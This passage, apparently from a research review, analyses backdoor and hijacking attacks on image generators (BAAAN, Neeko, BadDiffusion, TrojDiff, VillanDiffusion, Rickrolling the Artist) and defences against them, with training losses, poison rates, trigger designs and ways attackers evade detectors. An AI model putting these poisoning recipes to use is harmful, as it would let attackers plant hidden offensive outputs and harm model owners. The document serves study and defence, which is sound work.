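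Their experiments support this. For ReD and ReX, the closest of a million random outputs was no closer, or barely closer, to the devil icon than the closest from a clean generator. TrAIL leaked more, as did BAAAN on CIFAR-10, but none of the million pictures looked like the icon.

Sampling also assumes that the defender will recognise the target. This assumption fails for BAAAN's face generator, whose target is a woman's face. The generator often produces women's faces in ordinary use, so the defender couldn't detect the backdoor by seeing one.

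BAAAN's trigger is even less likely to come up by chance than the example with 128 positive numbers. The noise follows a standard normal distribution, in which nearly all values lie between −4 and 4. The probability of a value below −100 is about $10^{-2174}$, so random sampling will not find the trigger in practice. But the owner could block it by rejecting every vector with a number above 6 or below −6. With vectors of 100 numbers, this check would reject only about one legitimate input in five million.

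That check cannot detect a trigger that Rawat and colleagues drew from the normal distribution, because ordinary inputs are drawn from the same distribution. More elaborate checks have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) searched for inputs that make untampered GANs produce unrelated pictures, and shaped those inputs to look statistically normal. Almost all the inputs passed a standard test of whether their values came from the expected distribution.

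A better defence is to search deliberately for an input that brings the output close to a suspected target. In tests on the digit generator, this exposed every attack except ReX. Rawat and colleagues found a version of the search that worked on ReX, but it required knowing which weights the attacker had added. The ordinary search also requires a good guess at the target. The version they tested measures the distance to a specific picture, so a company that guesses only "pornography" may not have enough to go on.

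The owner can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Rawat and colleagues trained fresh copies of the corrupted digit generators to imitate the originals' ordinary outputs, without showing the copies the trigger. The distance between the triggered output and the devil icon rose from less than 1 to between 980 and 2,314, so the trigger no longer produced the icon. They warn that a company that downloaded a finished model may lack the skill and computing power to do this, and they didn't try it on a large model. Detection has remained difficult since the field moved to diffusion models. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that earlier detectors work well in standard cases but often fail when the poison rate is low or the trigger is hard to reconstruct.

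### A stop sign in a face generator

Digits and tiny photographs are toy problems, so Rawat and colleagues also attacked StyleGAN, which generates detailed 1,024-by-1,024-pixel pictures of human faces. Training it takes about 41 days on one high-end graphics processor, so few companies would want to train their own when they could download a finished copy. The target this time was a photograph of a stop sign, and the trigger was an ordinary random vector.

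The attack relied on an earlier discovery about the clean model. StyleGAN first turns the noise vector into a list of 512 numbers, then generates the image from 18 copies of that list. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, found that a StyleGAN trained only on faces could reproduce cats, dogs, cars and paintings if the 18 lists were allowed to differ. They could not get reasonable results with identical lists, which is how the model is normally used. The clean model could therefore already produce a stop sign, but not from normal inputs. Rawat and colleagues replaced the copying step with a trained layer that maps the trigger to the stop sign and every other input to the usual faces.

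This took less than a day on one processor. The new layer added 4.7 million parameters to the model's 26.2 million, an 18% increase, which the researchers judged too small to arouse immediate suspicion. Across 10,000 ordinary faces, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average. The triggered picture was clearly a stop sign, with some visible flaws in its middle and in the background.

Inspecting the weights did not help a defender, because the new layer had a normal structure. Rawat and colleagues concluded that the targeted search seemed to be the only way to find the backdoor. The search would have to use normal inputs, because even a clean StyleGAN can produce a stop sign if the defender supplies 18 different lists.

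The case study is good evidence that an attacker can cheaply corrupt an expensive face generator, but weaker evidence of how well the generator would reproduce a particular offensive picture. Abdal and colleagues tested only 25 images, none of them nudes, and their reconstruction error for paintings was about 11 times that for faces. Rawat and colleagues later shared notebooks and models that demonstrate the StyleGAN attack and a similar attack that makes a piano-music generator play a drum sound when triggered. The face demonstration used a stop sign as its target, so anyone could run it without seeing anything offensive.

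### Whether the mere possibility does damage

In the StyleGAN attack, someone still has to feed in the trigger. If a company's own computer draws the noise vectors, an outsider may be unable to supply it, and the hidden picture may never appear. Rawat and colleagues argue that a compliance officer would shut the model down anyway, but they offer no case in which this happened. When Levacher (2021) and his co-authors presented the work at Black Hat, a security conference, they claimed more cautiously in their abstract that the hidden content could do damage "when triggered".

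The video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* provides a rough test, because its original discs contained a sexual mini-game and nude versions of female characters that players could not reach in normal play. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice *Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc. and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006), the PlayStation version went on sale in October 2004 with a "Mature" rating. On 9 June 2005, two days after the PC version came out, enthusiasts posted a program that unlocked the mini-game. The ratings board revoked the rating on 20 July, the game became "Adults Only", and most retailers refused to sell it under that label. The FTC reported that the publisher put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million.

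So dormant sexual content can cost a company a great deal even if a normal customer would never see it. But the loss followed from public proof of the content, not from its mere presence. The discs had been on sale for about eight months before anyone published a way to unlock it, and the ratings board acted partly because the unlocking program had spread so widely. The comparison is also imperfect because the game's makers had put the content there themselves and not told the ratings board, whereas a company with a backdoored model could at least say that it was a victim.

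Research on clean generators makes the claim harder to defend. Pasquini and colleagues warned that a user who can study an untampered GAN could find inputs that make it produce pornographic or offensive pictures, and so deface a website that runs it. Their experiments used harmless pictures at 32 by 32 pixels. The method worked poorly on some generators, including those trained on coloured digits, but many reproduced pictures far outside their training data. If a compliance officer had to shut down every model for which some input might give an offensive picture, that would include many clean models. A backdoor must be worse for some other reason. The most plausible is that someone deliberately made the model able to produce a specific picture and can prove it publicly by publishing the trigger.

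Rawat and colleagues' argument that a company might have to scrap other systems trained on the generator's output is weaker still. If the backdoor is as stealthy as it appears in their experiments, the chance that a million randomly generated pictures included the target is negligible. The company could also check the pictures if it had kept them. The worry is more serious if the attacker influenced the random numbers. An attacker could supply sample code that fixes the starting point of the random number generator, and choose as the trigger a vector that this code is certain to produce, so that the company would generate the target picture itself.

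The claim therefore holds best for an attacker who wants to embarrass or blackmail a company, since the attacker can make the possibility public at any time. It has little bearing on harm to the people in the pictures. If the target is a fixed picture, the attacker must already have it to train the backdoor, and could do the same harm to the person in it by posting it online. A hidden class of pictures is different because the generator can then make new images.

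## Neeko: a face generator made to carry a second image task

An attacker who wants a generator to keep making new offensive pictures has to teach it a whole class of them. In *Neeko*, Chu, Liu and colleagues describe a way to do this by tampering only with the training data. In their scenario, someone hijacks a GAN built to generate faces so that it also produces synthetic pornography, and the owner gets the blame. Their experiments use handwritten digits and cartoon faces as the hidden pictures instead of pornography.

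Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) introduced model hijacking in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, which applied it to image classifiers. (Ahmed Salem also led the work on BAAAN and co-wrote *Neeko*.) A hijacked classifier does its advertised job and secretly performs a second one for the attacker. One of their examples is a classifier that looks harmless but recognises faces in pornographic films. The attacker submits a doctored picture and translates the answer with a private code, in which "truck" might mean the digit 3. *Two-in-One* (2023) extends the idea to models that write text, where the attacker finds the hidden answer by counting certain signs in the output.

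Chu and colleagues hid the second picture in the pixels, because somebody has to be able to look at a generator's output and recognise the hidden picture. With a classifier, which returns only a label, the hidden information in a doctored picture can take a form that no human could see.

### One picture inside another

Software that shrinks a picture often uses only a few of its pixels. To reduce a picture from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32, the simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block of 64. Someone who changes only those pixels can make a photograph that looks like a face at full size but like something else when shrunk. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, explain that this attack works against several common shrinking methods, but not against those that give every pixel equal weight.

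Chu and colleagues trained a network to make such pictures by minimising a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \,\lVert c - f\rVert_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert \text{shrink}(c) - h\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the face, $h$ is the hidden picture and $c$ is the doctored picture. The first term keeps the doctored picture close to the face at full size, and the second makes it match the hidden picture once shrunk. These terms resemble the stealth and fidelity losses of a backdoor, but they apply to the training pictures rather than the generator. The network doctored 36,000 pictures in about 100 minutes, after up to five hours of training. An older method, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each picture, took three and a half days.

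The attacker then contributes the doctored pictures to the owner's training data, and the owner trains the GAN as usual. The GAN learns to imitate the altered pixels along with everything else, so the new faces it generates contain new hidden pictures.

### A secret applied to the output

A generator hijacked with Neeko takes ordinary random numbers as input, with no trigger, and some of the faces it produces carry a hidden picture. Shrinking one of these faces to a secret size with a secret method reveals the picture. Salem and colleagues treat a backdoor as a special case of hijacking, in which the hidden task is to produce a fixed output when the input contains a trigger.

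An outsider therefore doesn't have to supply the noise. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues that noise triggers have little practical value because they require an outsider to do so. An attacker who does control the noise can select vectors that produce doctored faces, since Chu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate these from vectors that produce clean faces.

The attacker risks being discovered. BAAAN's trigger would never come up in random sampling, but about 28% of the faces from a generator hijacked with cartoons carry a hidden picture. An inspector who shrank ten of the generator's faces in the right way would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one hidden picture.

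### Faces, X-rays and cartoons

The main experiments used StyleGAN3, a later version of the face generator that Rawat and colleagues attacked. Its original task was to generate faces from the CelebA or FFHQ collections, or chest X-rays. The hidden pictures were MNIST digits or faces from two collections of cartoon characters. Doctored pictures made up 30% of the training data, or 36,000 of the 120,000 pictures for CelebA and for the X-rays. Every hidden picture was one-eighth as wide as the picture that concealed it, either 16 or 32 pixels across.

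Chu and colleagues compared the doctored training pictures with the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as two pictures become more alike. All the combinations stayed above 25 decibels, the level they took to mean strong similarity. At 25 decibels, pixel values differ by a root-mean-square average of about 14 on a scale from 0 to 255. The overall difference is small because most pixels hardly change.

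The hijacked generators still made good faces. With digits hidden in CelebA, the FID was 4.99, 1.36 worse than for a clean model. With cartoons hidden in faces, the increase was also below 2. For all the face generators, between 28% and 29% of outputs carried a hidden picture, close to the 30% in the training data. Chu and colleagues call this share the attack success rate, but it can't be compared with success rates for triggered backdoors, where the ideal is 100%. It also doesn't measure the quality of the hidden pictures.

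The quality of the hidden images varied a great deal. On an earlier version of the generator, StyleGAN2, the hidden digits had an FID of 6.01 and the hidden cartoons 42.61. Chu and colleagues think FID understates how good the cartoons look, because it is sensitive to changes of scale. The X-ray generator did worst. Its hidden cartoons had an FID of 69.93, only 22% of its outputs carried one, and the FID of its ordinary output rose above 20.

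### Whether the owner would notice

Chu and colleagues conclude that Neeko is difficult to detect, but their evidence is thin. In one test they used standard clustering methods to sort 200 CelebA pictures into groups. They state that 30% of the pictures, or 60, were doctored, yet the two groups they report contain 30 and 70 doctored pictures, or 100 in total. Despite this discrepancy, the clustering probably did fail to separate the doctored pictures from the rest, since they made up about half of each group.

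Another test compared a picture's colours before and after shrinking. A doctored picture looked suspicious at 32 pixels across but not at 50 or 100. Chu and colleagues argue that only the attacker knows the right size, so a defender would have to try many sizes. But a square picture 256 pixels across has only 255 smaller square sizes, and a computer can try them all.

Quiring and colleagues had already tested detectors much more thoroughly, on 585 attacked photographs for each combination of shrinking method and software. When the defender knew the size and method, the best detectors caught 99% to 100% of attacks that changed the whole shrunken picture. Even a simple comparison of colours was right almost 99% of the time. If these detectors work as well on Neeko's pictures, nearly a third of the training set would fail the test at the correct size, which a defender would easily notice.

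Their strongest detectors check a picture's frequency spectrum, a description of its repeating patterns, for regular marks left by the altered pixels. Chu and colleagues saw such marks in their own doctored pictures. They object that a person would have to inspect the marks, but Quiring and colleagues had automated this. They also note that an attacker can make the marks fainter by raising $\lambda$, though this worsens the colours in the hidden picture. This second point is fair, because Quiring and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about the frequency test could evade it. Tests that compared pixels directly were more robust.

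The basic attack can also fail if a doctored picture is shifted slightly, which can stop the hidden one from appearing. Chu and colleagues responded with a version in which a small decoding network, trained by the attacker, replaces ordinary shrinking. It recovered the hidden pictures from all 200 shifted or mirrored examples that they checked by eye. It also improved the FID of the hidden pictures by 10.72 but worsened that of the faces by 3.42. Checking a picture at every size might not expose this version, since the hidden picture may be visible only to someone with the decoder.

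### From digits to pornography

The pornography scenario requires an attacker to hide sexual pictures in the training data and the GAN to learn to make more of them. The experiments are good evidence that the hiding would work. It depends on pixel position, not on what the pixels show. A hiding network trained on cartoons and CelebA faces worked almost as well on digits, X-rays and FFHQ faces, with PSNR between 29 and 30 decibels each time, so nude photographs should be no harder to conceal.

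The learning depends much more on the content of the images. Salem and colleagues had found this in hijacked classifiers, which recognised hidden digits with over 99% accuracy but small photographs from CIFAR-10 with only 58.6%, even with an improved attack. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on how complex the hidden pictures are and how much they resemble the original ones. Early trials that combined CelebA faces with photographs of churches gave unsatisfactory results.

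The cartoons narrow the gap somewhat, because they are colourful and varied, and a generator that can learn them is not limited to ten simple shapes. But a cartoon avatar is still a head, usually facing the viewer, and the generator is already learning to draw heads. A photograph of a naked body has less in common with a portrait. *InsetGAN for Full-Body Image Generation* (2022) reports that even a GAN devoted to clothed, full-length figures sometimes produced misshapen body parts, because hands and feet appear in so many different places. *StyleGAN-Human* (2022) simplified the same task by excluding pictures in which one person blocks the view of another, which would rule out a lot of pornography.

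Neeko is also limited by the size of its hidden pictures, which are at most 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. *StyleGAN-Human* rejected an existing collection of photographs for human generation because its resolution was too low, even though those photographs had eight times as many pixels. If hidden pictures stayed one-eighth as wide as the faces, a generator of faces 1,024 pixels across could hide pictures 128 pixels across, but Chu and colleagues didn't try this. At 32 pixels across, flaws such as a badly drawn hand hardly show. A hijacked face generator might well produce tiny, crude pictures that viewers would recognise as naked bodies, but it is much less likely to produce a convincing picture of a particular person.

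The attacker would also need a lot of data. Chu and colleagues found that the number of doctored pictures matters more than their share of the dataset. When they kept the number at roughly 60,000 and added other pictures until the share fell from 70% to 30%, the FID of the hidden pictures worsened by only 2.87. An attacker can therefore make the doctored pictures less conspicuous by using a larger dataset, but must still supply tens of thousands of them. By contrast, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Osmosis Distillation*, hijacked classifiers with 50 samples per class. Training a generator to produce bodies would probably take more pictures than training it to produce cartoons. *StyleGAN-Human* used 230,000, and *UnitedHuman* (2023) attributes the limited range of poses and clothing in its results mainly to its smaller training set.

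Chen and colleagues did test a hidden sexual function, in their LoRA adapters. The secret key produced sexual images between 85% and 99% of the time, depending on the adapter. They needed no sexual pictures for training because they linked the key to something the underlying model could already draw. A GAN trained only on faces has no such ability. Their result is strong evidence that an attacker can hide pornography in a general image model, but it doesn't show whether the same is possible with Neeko.

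### Blame and free computing

The claim that the owner could be blamed is more plausible for Neeko than for a GAN with a secret trigger. An accuser would need only some of Neeko's pictures at their original size and instructions for shrinking them, not access to the model. Pictures that the owner published months earlier would serve as proof. There is also more reason to worry about other systems trained on Neeko's output, because nearly three in ten pictures would contain the hidden material.

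The owner would also have a better defence. The training data would still contain tens of thousands of doctored pictures with regular marks that show tampering, and a company that kept records could trace them to a supplier. If the hidden pictures appear only through the attacker's own decoder, the owner could argue that the decoder produces them. Chu and colleagues give no example of an owner blamed for hidden outputs and don't discuss what an owner would have to prove. As with a triggered GAN, the damage would depend on someone publishing the hidden pictures.

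The other harm they describe is parasitic computing, in which an attacker uses the owner's model for free. They estimate that training StyleGAN3 at its highest resolution costs about $2,391 and that hosting a GAN costs at least $1.375 an hour, or about $12,000 a year. But the attacker's hidden pictures are at most 32 pixels across, and a generator for pictures that small would be far cheaper to train. Anyone who only wants pornography can get full-sized pictures from free tools. The argument made more sense for classifiers, where the attacker gets a usable answer to each query.

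The published abstract of *Neeko* (2025) adds that attackers could evade rules on deepfakes and synthetic images. Concealment is a more believable motive than saving money, but someone who can hide a picture inside a face can send it to another person without hijacking a GAN. Chu and colleagues also expect the attack to extend easily to diffusion models, which they did not test. But Stable Diffusion compresses its training pictures before learning from them, which might destroy a signal carried by scattered pixels.

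The paper has no ethics section and doesn't mention whether the code will be released. Its conclusion raises ethical concerns about attackers who exploit illegal or copyrighted data, but not about the study itself. Chu and colleagues don't explain why they used digits and cartoons instead of pornography. They describe the collections as benchmarks, so they may have chosen them for convenience. Salem and colleagues said in a footnote that the code for the original classifier attack was available, but the project page, *Model Hijacking* by AhmedSalem2, had only a notice that the code would be released soon.

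## Diffusion models trained to return a chosen picture

Attackers can build a backdoor into a diffusion model by changing the noise that the network learns to remove. The first two attacks of this kind, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, appeared in late 2022 and early 2023. Both attack generators that take no text, so the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise.

### How BadDiffusion works

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes an attacker who publishes a tampered copy of a well-known model. A user downloads it, checks the quality of its pictures, perhaps by computing the FID, and accepts the model if the quality is as good as the attacker promised.

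In normal training, the forward process turns a picture $x_0$ into noise over $T$ steps. A formula gives the noisy picture at any step $t$ directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from the standard normal distribution. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the picture fades as the noise grows.

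BadDiffusion adds a second forward process for the poisoned examples:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The target picture is $y$, and $r$ is an ordinary training picture with the trigger pasted onto it. As $y$ fades, $r$ replaces it, so the process moves towards noise plus $r$, whereas the normal process ends in pure noise.

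The network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to reverse both processes. Its loss for each example depends on whether the attacker has poisoned it:

$$\text{clean: } \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 \qquad \text{poisoned: } \lVert \epsilon + c_t\,r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\rVert^2$$

$$c_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

In the last line, $\alpha_t$ is the single-step version of $\bar\alpha_t$ and stays just below 1. The factor $c_t$ rises from almost 0 to about one half. The network learns to predict only the noise for a clean example, and the noise plus a portion of the trigger picture for a poisoned one. When the finished model starts from noise that contains the trigger, it gradually subtracts the noise and the trigger until only the target remains.

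The procedure for generating pictures doesn't change, so the user can run the model with ordinary software. An outsider usually can't supply the starting noise, but Chou and colleagues also tested image repair, in which the user gives the model a damaged picture to restore. When the damaged picture contained a trigger, the model produced the target, so an outsider might activate the backdoor by uploading a photograph with the trigger in it.

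### Eyeglasses and a cat

For the main demonstration, Chou and colleagues took a public model that Google had trained on celebrity faces, 256 pixels across, and trained it for another 100 passes through the data. The trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a photograph of a cat. They explain that the cat is a proof of concept for the inappropriate picture a real attacker might choose. The appendix to the preprint, *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), gives results for several poison rates, meaning the share of training examples the attacker altered.

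| Poison rate | FID without the trigger | Squared error between the triggered output and the cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (untouched model) | 8.43 | 0.385 |
| 20% | 7.43 | 0.00326 |
| 30% | 7.25 | 0.000257 |
| 50% | 7.51 | 0.0000167 |

At a poison rate of 50%, a typical pixel differed from the cat photograph by at most about one brightness level out of 255. Chou and colleagues consider a rate of 20% enough for a successful attack on this model.

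The FID was better after the attack, but this may be due to the 100 extra training passes rather than the backdoor. A fair comparison needs a clean model with the same extra training. The appendix mentions such a control for a smaller generator trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. It reports an FID of 28.59 and describes this as better than the untouched model's 14.83, but a lower FID is better, so either the number or the description is wrong. The face results also come from a single training run.

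On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues tried ten combinations of trigger and target, with targets such as a shoe and a hat. They conclude that a poison rate of 5% is sufficient in most cases, but their figures suggest that the rate needed is closer to 10%. At 5%, the average error was still between 30% and 68% of the untouched model's, probably because the target appeared only some of the time. At 10%, the average error was below 0.01 in all ten combinations.

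### From one picture to a class

The attacker in Chen, Song and Li's *TrojDiff* (2023) can choose a whole class as the target, from inside or outside the training data, as well as a single picture. The forward process for poisoned examples resembles BadDiffusion's:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\left[\gamma\,\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\delta\right]$$

The trigger is $\delta$, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the final mixture is noise. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6. Their two triggers were a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole of the noise and a white square in the corner. When the target is a class, $y$ is a different member of that class each time.

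The table shows the averages for the two triggers. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each triggered output belonged to the target class, and ran it on real pictures for comparison.

| Generator | Target | Attack success rate or squared error | Real pictures that pass the same test | FID without the trigger (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Horses | 84.7% | 90.0% | 4.72 (4.60) |
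| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten eights | 99.6% | 99.4% | 4.80 (4.60) |
| CIFAR-10 | One picture of Mickey Mouse | 0.0000125 | – | 4.61 (4.60) |
| Faces | Smiling faces with heavy makeup and a slightly open mouth | 94.7% | 89.6% | 5.65 (5.88) |
| Faces | Handwritten eights | 99.5% | 99.6% | 5.55 (5.88) |
| Faces | One picture of Mickey Mouse | 0.000138 | – | 5.80 (5.88) |

Here the clean models had the same extra training, so the FID comparison is fair. The backdoor barely reduced the quality of ordinary images. The reported success rates understate how often the attack worked, because the classifier recognised only 90% of real horses.

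They don't measure variety, though, so a model that produced the same few horses over and over could score just as well. Chen and colleagues report recall, which measures how much of the real variety a generator covers, for ordinary outputs but not for triggered ones.

They also suggest that a class is harder to learn than a single picture, because the FID on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher for the two class targets. The order was reversed on faces. The idea is plausible, but these small differences are poor evidence for it.

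Unlike BadDiffusion, TrojDiff produces its target only if someone runs the attacker's own version of the generating procedure, because the normal one doesn't account for the trigger. This practical limitation makes it more useful to an attacker who wants to use the hidden function privately than to one who wants to shock an unsuspecting user.

### Faster samplers and text prompts

A sampler is the procedure that turns the network's predictions into a picture. The original sampler takes about a thousand steps and adds a little fresh noise after each. Faster samplers need perhaps 20 to 50 steps, and many add no fresh noise. BadDiffusion mostly fails with these. In one test at a poison rate of 10%, the error between the output and the target picture was 0.0095 with the original sampler and 0.128 with a faster one, not much below the untouched model's 0.148.

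In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) traced this failure to a factor of two. A sampler that adds no fresh noise removes only half as much of the network's prediction at each step as one that does, so the trigger's portion of the prediction must be twice as large. VillanDiffusion adjusts the training loss to make it so. On CIFAR-10, the new attack worked with seven samplers in nine configurations, again at a poison rate of about 10%. It also worked on latent diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion. The attack was less stealthy on faces, where the FID rose by between 25% and 85% at a poison rate of 20%, though Chou and colleagues believe longer training would reduce this.

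VillanDiffusion also attacks Stable Diffusion with triggers in the prompt. An earlier attack, *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered the text encoder, but VillanDiffusion leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter for the diffusion network. This needs no drift towards a trigger picture. The network learns in the normal way from poisoned examples that pair a caption containing the trigger word with the target.

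Because the encoder stays fixed, the attack's success depends heavily on the choice of trigger word. If adding the word barely changes the caption's embedding, the network can't distinguish a triggered prompt from an ordinary one and may produce the target for both. Chou and colleagues tested triggers on two datasets, one of faces and one of Pokémon. The made-up word "mignneko" clearly changed the embeddings and worked on both datasets. "Anonymous" worked on the faces but badly on the Pokémon, where it hardly changed the captions' embeddings.

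The target was again a fixed picture, which for the Pokémon model was a cat. Stable Diffusion can draw a huge range of scenes, so this experiment covers very little of what an attacker could make it produce.

### What a fixed cartoon proves

With a single target picture, the network's task is close to simple subtraction. Rearranging TrojDiff's formula gives the noise exactly:

$$\epsilon = \frac{x'_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(1-\gamma)\,\delta}{\gamma\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

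If $y$ is always the same picture, everything on the right except the noisy input $x'_t$ is fixed for a given step. A network that has stored the target and the trigger can then compute the noise without having learned anything about what the target shows. If $y$ is a different horse each time, the network has to infer which horse is under the noise from the faint traces that remain and from what it has learned about how horses vary.

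A cat or a cartoon is a good stand-in for one particular explicit photograph because the training calculation involves only pixel values. Chou and colleagues found that a more complex target was not necessarily harder to train into a model. At a poison rate of 50%, with a grey box as the trigger, the CIFAR-10 model had an FID (lower is better) of 10.3 with the hat target and 20.1 with a plain shape in the corner of the picture. They think colourful or complex targets stop the model from fitting the target too closely at the expense of everything else. A later attack on ControlNet, an add-on for steering Stable Diffusion, used a fixed explicit image.

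As with the GANs, a backdoor with a fixed target only returns a picture the attacker already has, so the Mickey Mouse result is not evidence that a backdoored model could generate new sexual images. The horses, eights and smiling faces are better evidence, but the generators already made horses and faces, and an eight is a very simple shape. The horse pictures were also only 32 pixels across, and the faces 64. No model in the three papers learned to generate a complicated class that it didn't already know, which would be necessary to turn a face generator into a generator of naked bodies.

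This distinction seems to have had little influence on the choice of targets. Chou and colleagues say what their cat represents but don't discuss whether generating a class of explicit pictures would be harder. Chen and colleagues built their face classes from the three most evenly balanced attributes in the dataset. They worry mainly that tainted pictures will spoil other models trained on them, and horses are a reasonable target for studying that.

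### Detection and removal

Chou and colleagues found the first defence by accident. Clipping every pixel value to the normal range after each sampling step largely stops BadDiffusion's trigger from working. In a test with the hat as the target and a 20% poison rate, clipping raised the error in reproducing the hat from 0.00001 to 0.11 and left the FID at 8.9. But when they tried clipping against VillanDiffusion, it made ordinary pictures worse with most of the faster samplers, and the backdoor usually survived.

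*DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach and inspects the starting noise. It counts how many of the noise values fall into each of 50 ranges and measures how far the result departs from that of ordinary noise. Sui and colleagues set the threshold so that more than 99.8% of clean inputs would pass. For the CIFAR-10 model the threshold was 0.067, while TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183 on average and BadDiffusion's glasses 0.269. The check caught every triggered input from both attacks. Sui and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows about the check can design a trigger that passes it.

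A defender who has only the model must reconstruct the trigger. *Diff-Cleanse*, by Jiang and colleagues, does this by searching for a pattern that, when added to the noise, makes the outputs resemble one another. Clean models also have such patterns, but these usually produce a plain colour or static, so the search excludes pictures with too little or too much detail. The defence flags the model if at least half of the outputs are then very similar, as measured by an image-recognition network. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models and report accuracy between 97% and 100% for each type of model.

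To remove the backdoor, they delete the 1% to 2% of the network's channels that respond most to the reconstructed trigger and least to ordinary noise, then retrain the model briefly. This cut the attack success rate almost to zero but raised FID by 2.8 to 4.1. They describe the loss of quality as minimal, but an increase of 4 would nearly double the FID of the CIFAR-10 models that Chen and colleagues attacked.

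*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) reconstructs the trigger from its effect on the network's predictions. In a model with BadDiffusion's backdoor, each prediction contains the trigger multiplied by the factor $c_t$ from the training loss. This factor doesn't depend on the trigger, so the defender can plant their own trigger in a copy of the suspect model, measure the factor at each step, and use those measurements to solve for the unknown trigger.

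An earlier method, Elijah, used only the first denoising step and assumed a factor of 0.5. Truong and Le criticise this as an unjustified guess, but with their settings the formula for $c_t$ gives 0.503 at that step, very close to Elijah's value. Elijah's weakness was more likely that it ignored the other steps.

PureDiffusion's triggers generally worked better than Elijah's. When the true trigger was a tree shape and the target was a cat, PureDiffusion's reconstruction produced the cat every time and Elijah's produced it 25% of the time. When the trigger was a large stop sign and the target was a hat, the rates were 69% and 0%. In one case PureDiffusion's reconstruction succeeded 100% of the time, while the attacker's original trigger succeeded only 62.5% of the time. Allowing for rounding, the success rates are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that each was measured on only 16 pictures.

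### Whether these defences would catch varied explicit pictures

All three papers tested their defences on the harmless targets of the original attacks or on similar ones, so their performance against harmful targets has to be inferred from how the methods work. DisDet examines only the input noise, so it should catch a given trigger equally well whether the target is a cat or a whole class of explicit pictures. It cannot detect a trigger that is a word in a prompt.

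*Diff-Cleanse* depends much more on the target, because it looks for outputs that resemble one another. It flagged all the TrojDiff models, including those with class targets. But its reconstructed triggers produced the target 100% of the time when the target was one picture, 71% when it was a class from the training data and 73% when it was a class from outside it. That drop might not matter for explicit pictures, because at a rate of 71%, five outputs would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one, and a person would recognise it immediately.

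The greater risk is that the search never finds the trigger. Horses and handwritten eights are narrow classes, whereas explicit pictures vary in pose, framing and the number of people shown. The pictures might not be similar enough to one another to guide the search or reach the threshold. Removal would then fail too, because the method needs a reconstructed trigger to decide which channels to delete. According to Jiang and colleagues, Elijah's removal method covers only single-picture targets.

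PureDiffusion looks more promising for varied targets, because it searches for a trigger by its effect on the model's predictions rather than by the similarity of the outputs. Only its final test, which checks whether the model keeps returning the same picture, depends on a fixed target. A defender could replace that test with an NSFW classifier, a model that scores how likely a picture is to be explicit. Truong and Le didn't try this, and they evaluated the method mainly against BadDiffusion, which always has a single target.

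On text-to-image models, the detectors that Jiang, He and colleagues ran on CBACT2I did well when the backdoor's target was a fixed picture but badly when it was a change of style. They might also miss a backdoor that undressed the people in whatever scene the user asked for, which would be more like a change of style because most of the requested scene would remain.

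## Rickrolling the Artist: harmless targets, and the same method used to block nudity

An attacker can control a text-to-image model by tampering with its text encoder and leaving the diffusion network unchanged. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022; final version 2023) presented the first backdoor of this kind. The title refers to an internet prank that surprises people with a music video by the singer Rick Astley. In the paper's opening illustration, the user asks for boats on a lake, but one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic instead of Latin, and Stable Diffusion draws Astley.

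### Training a copy of the encoder

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker copies this encoder and trains only the copy, using the original as its teacher. If $E$ is the original and $\tilde E$ is the copy, the two losses are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\left(E(y_t),\, \tilde E(v \oplus t)\right)$$

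$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} d\left(E(w),\, \tilde E(w)\right)$$

Here $v$ and $w$ are ordinary captions from the batches $X$ and $X'$, $v \oplus t$ is a caption with the trigger inserted, and $y_t$ is the prompt the attacker wants the model to illustrate. The distance $d$ shrinks as two embeddings become more alike. The backdoor loss therefore moves the copy's embedding of a triggered caption towards the original's embedding of the target prompt. The utility loss keeps the copy's embeddings of all other captions where they were. The attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$, with $\beta$ usually set to 0.1.

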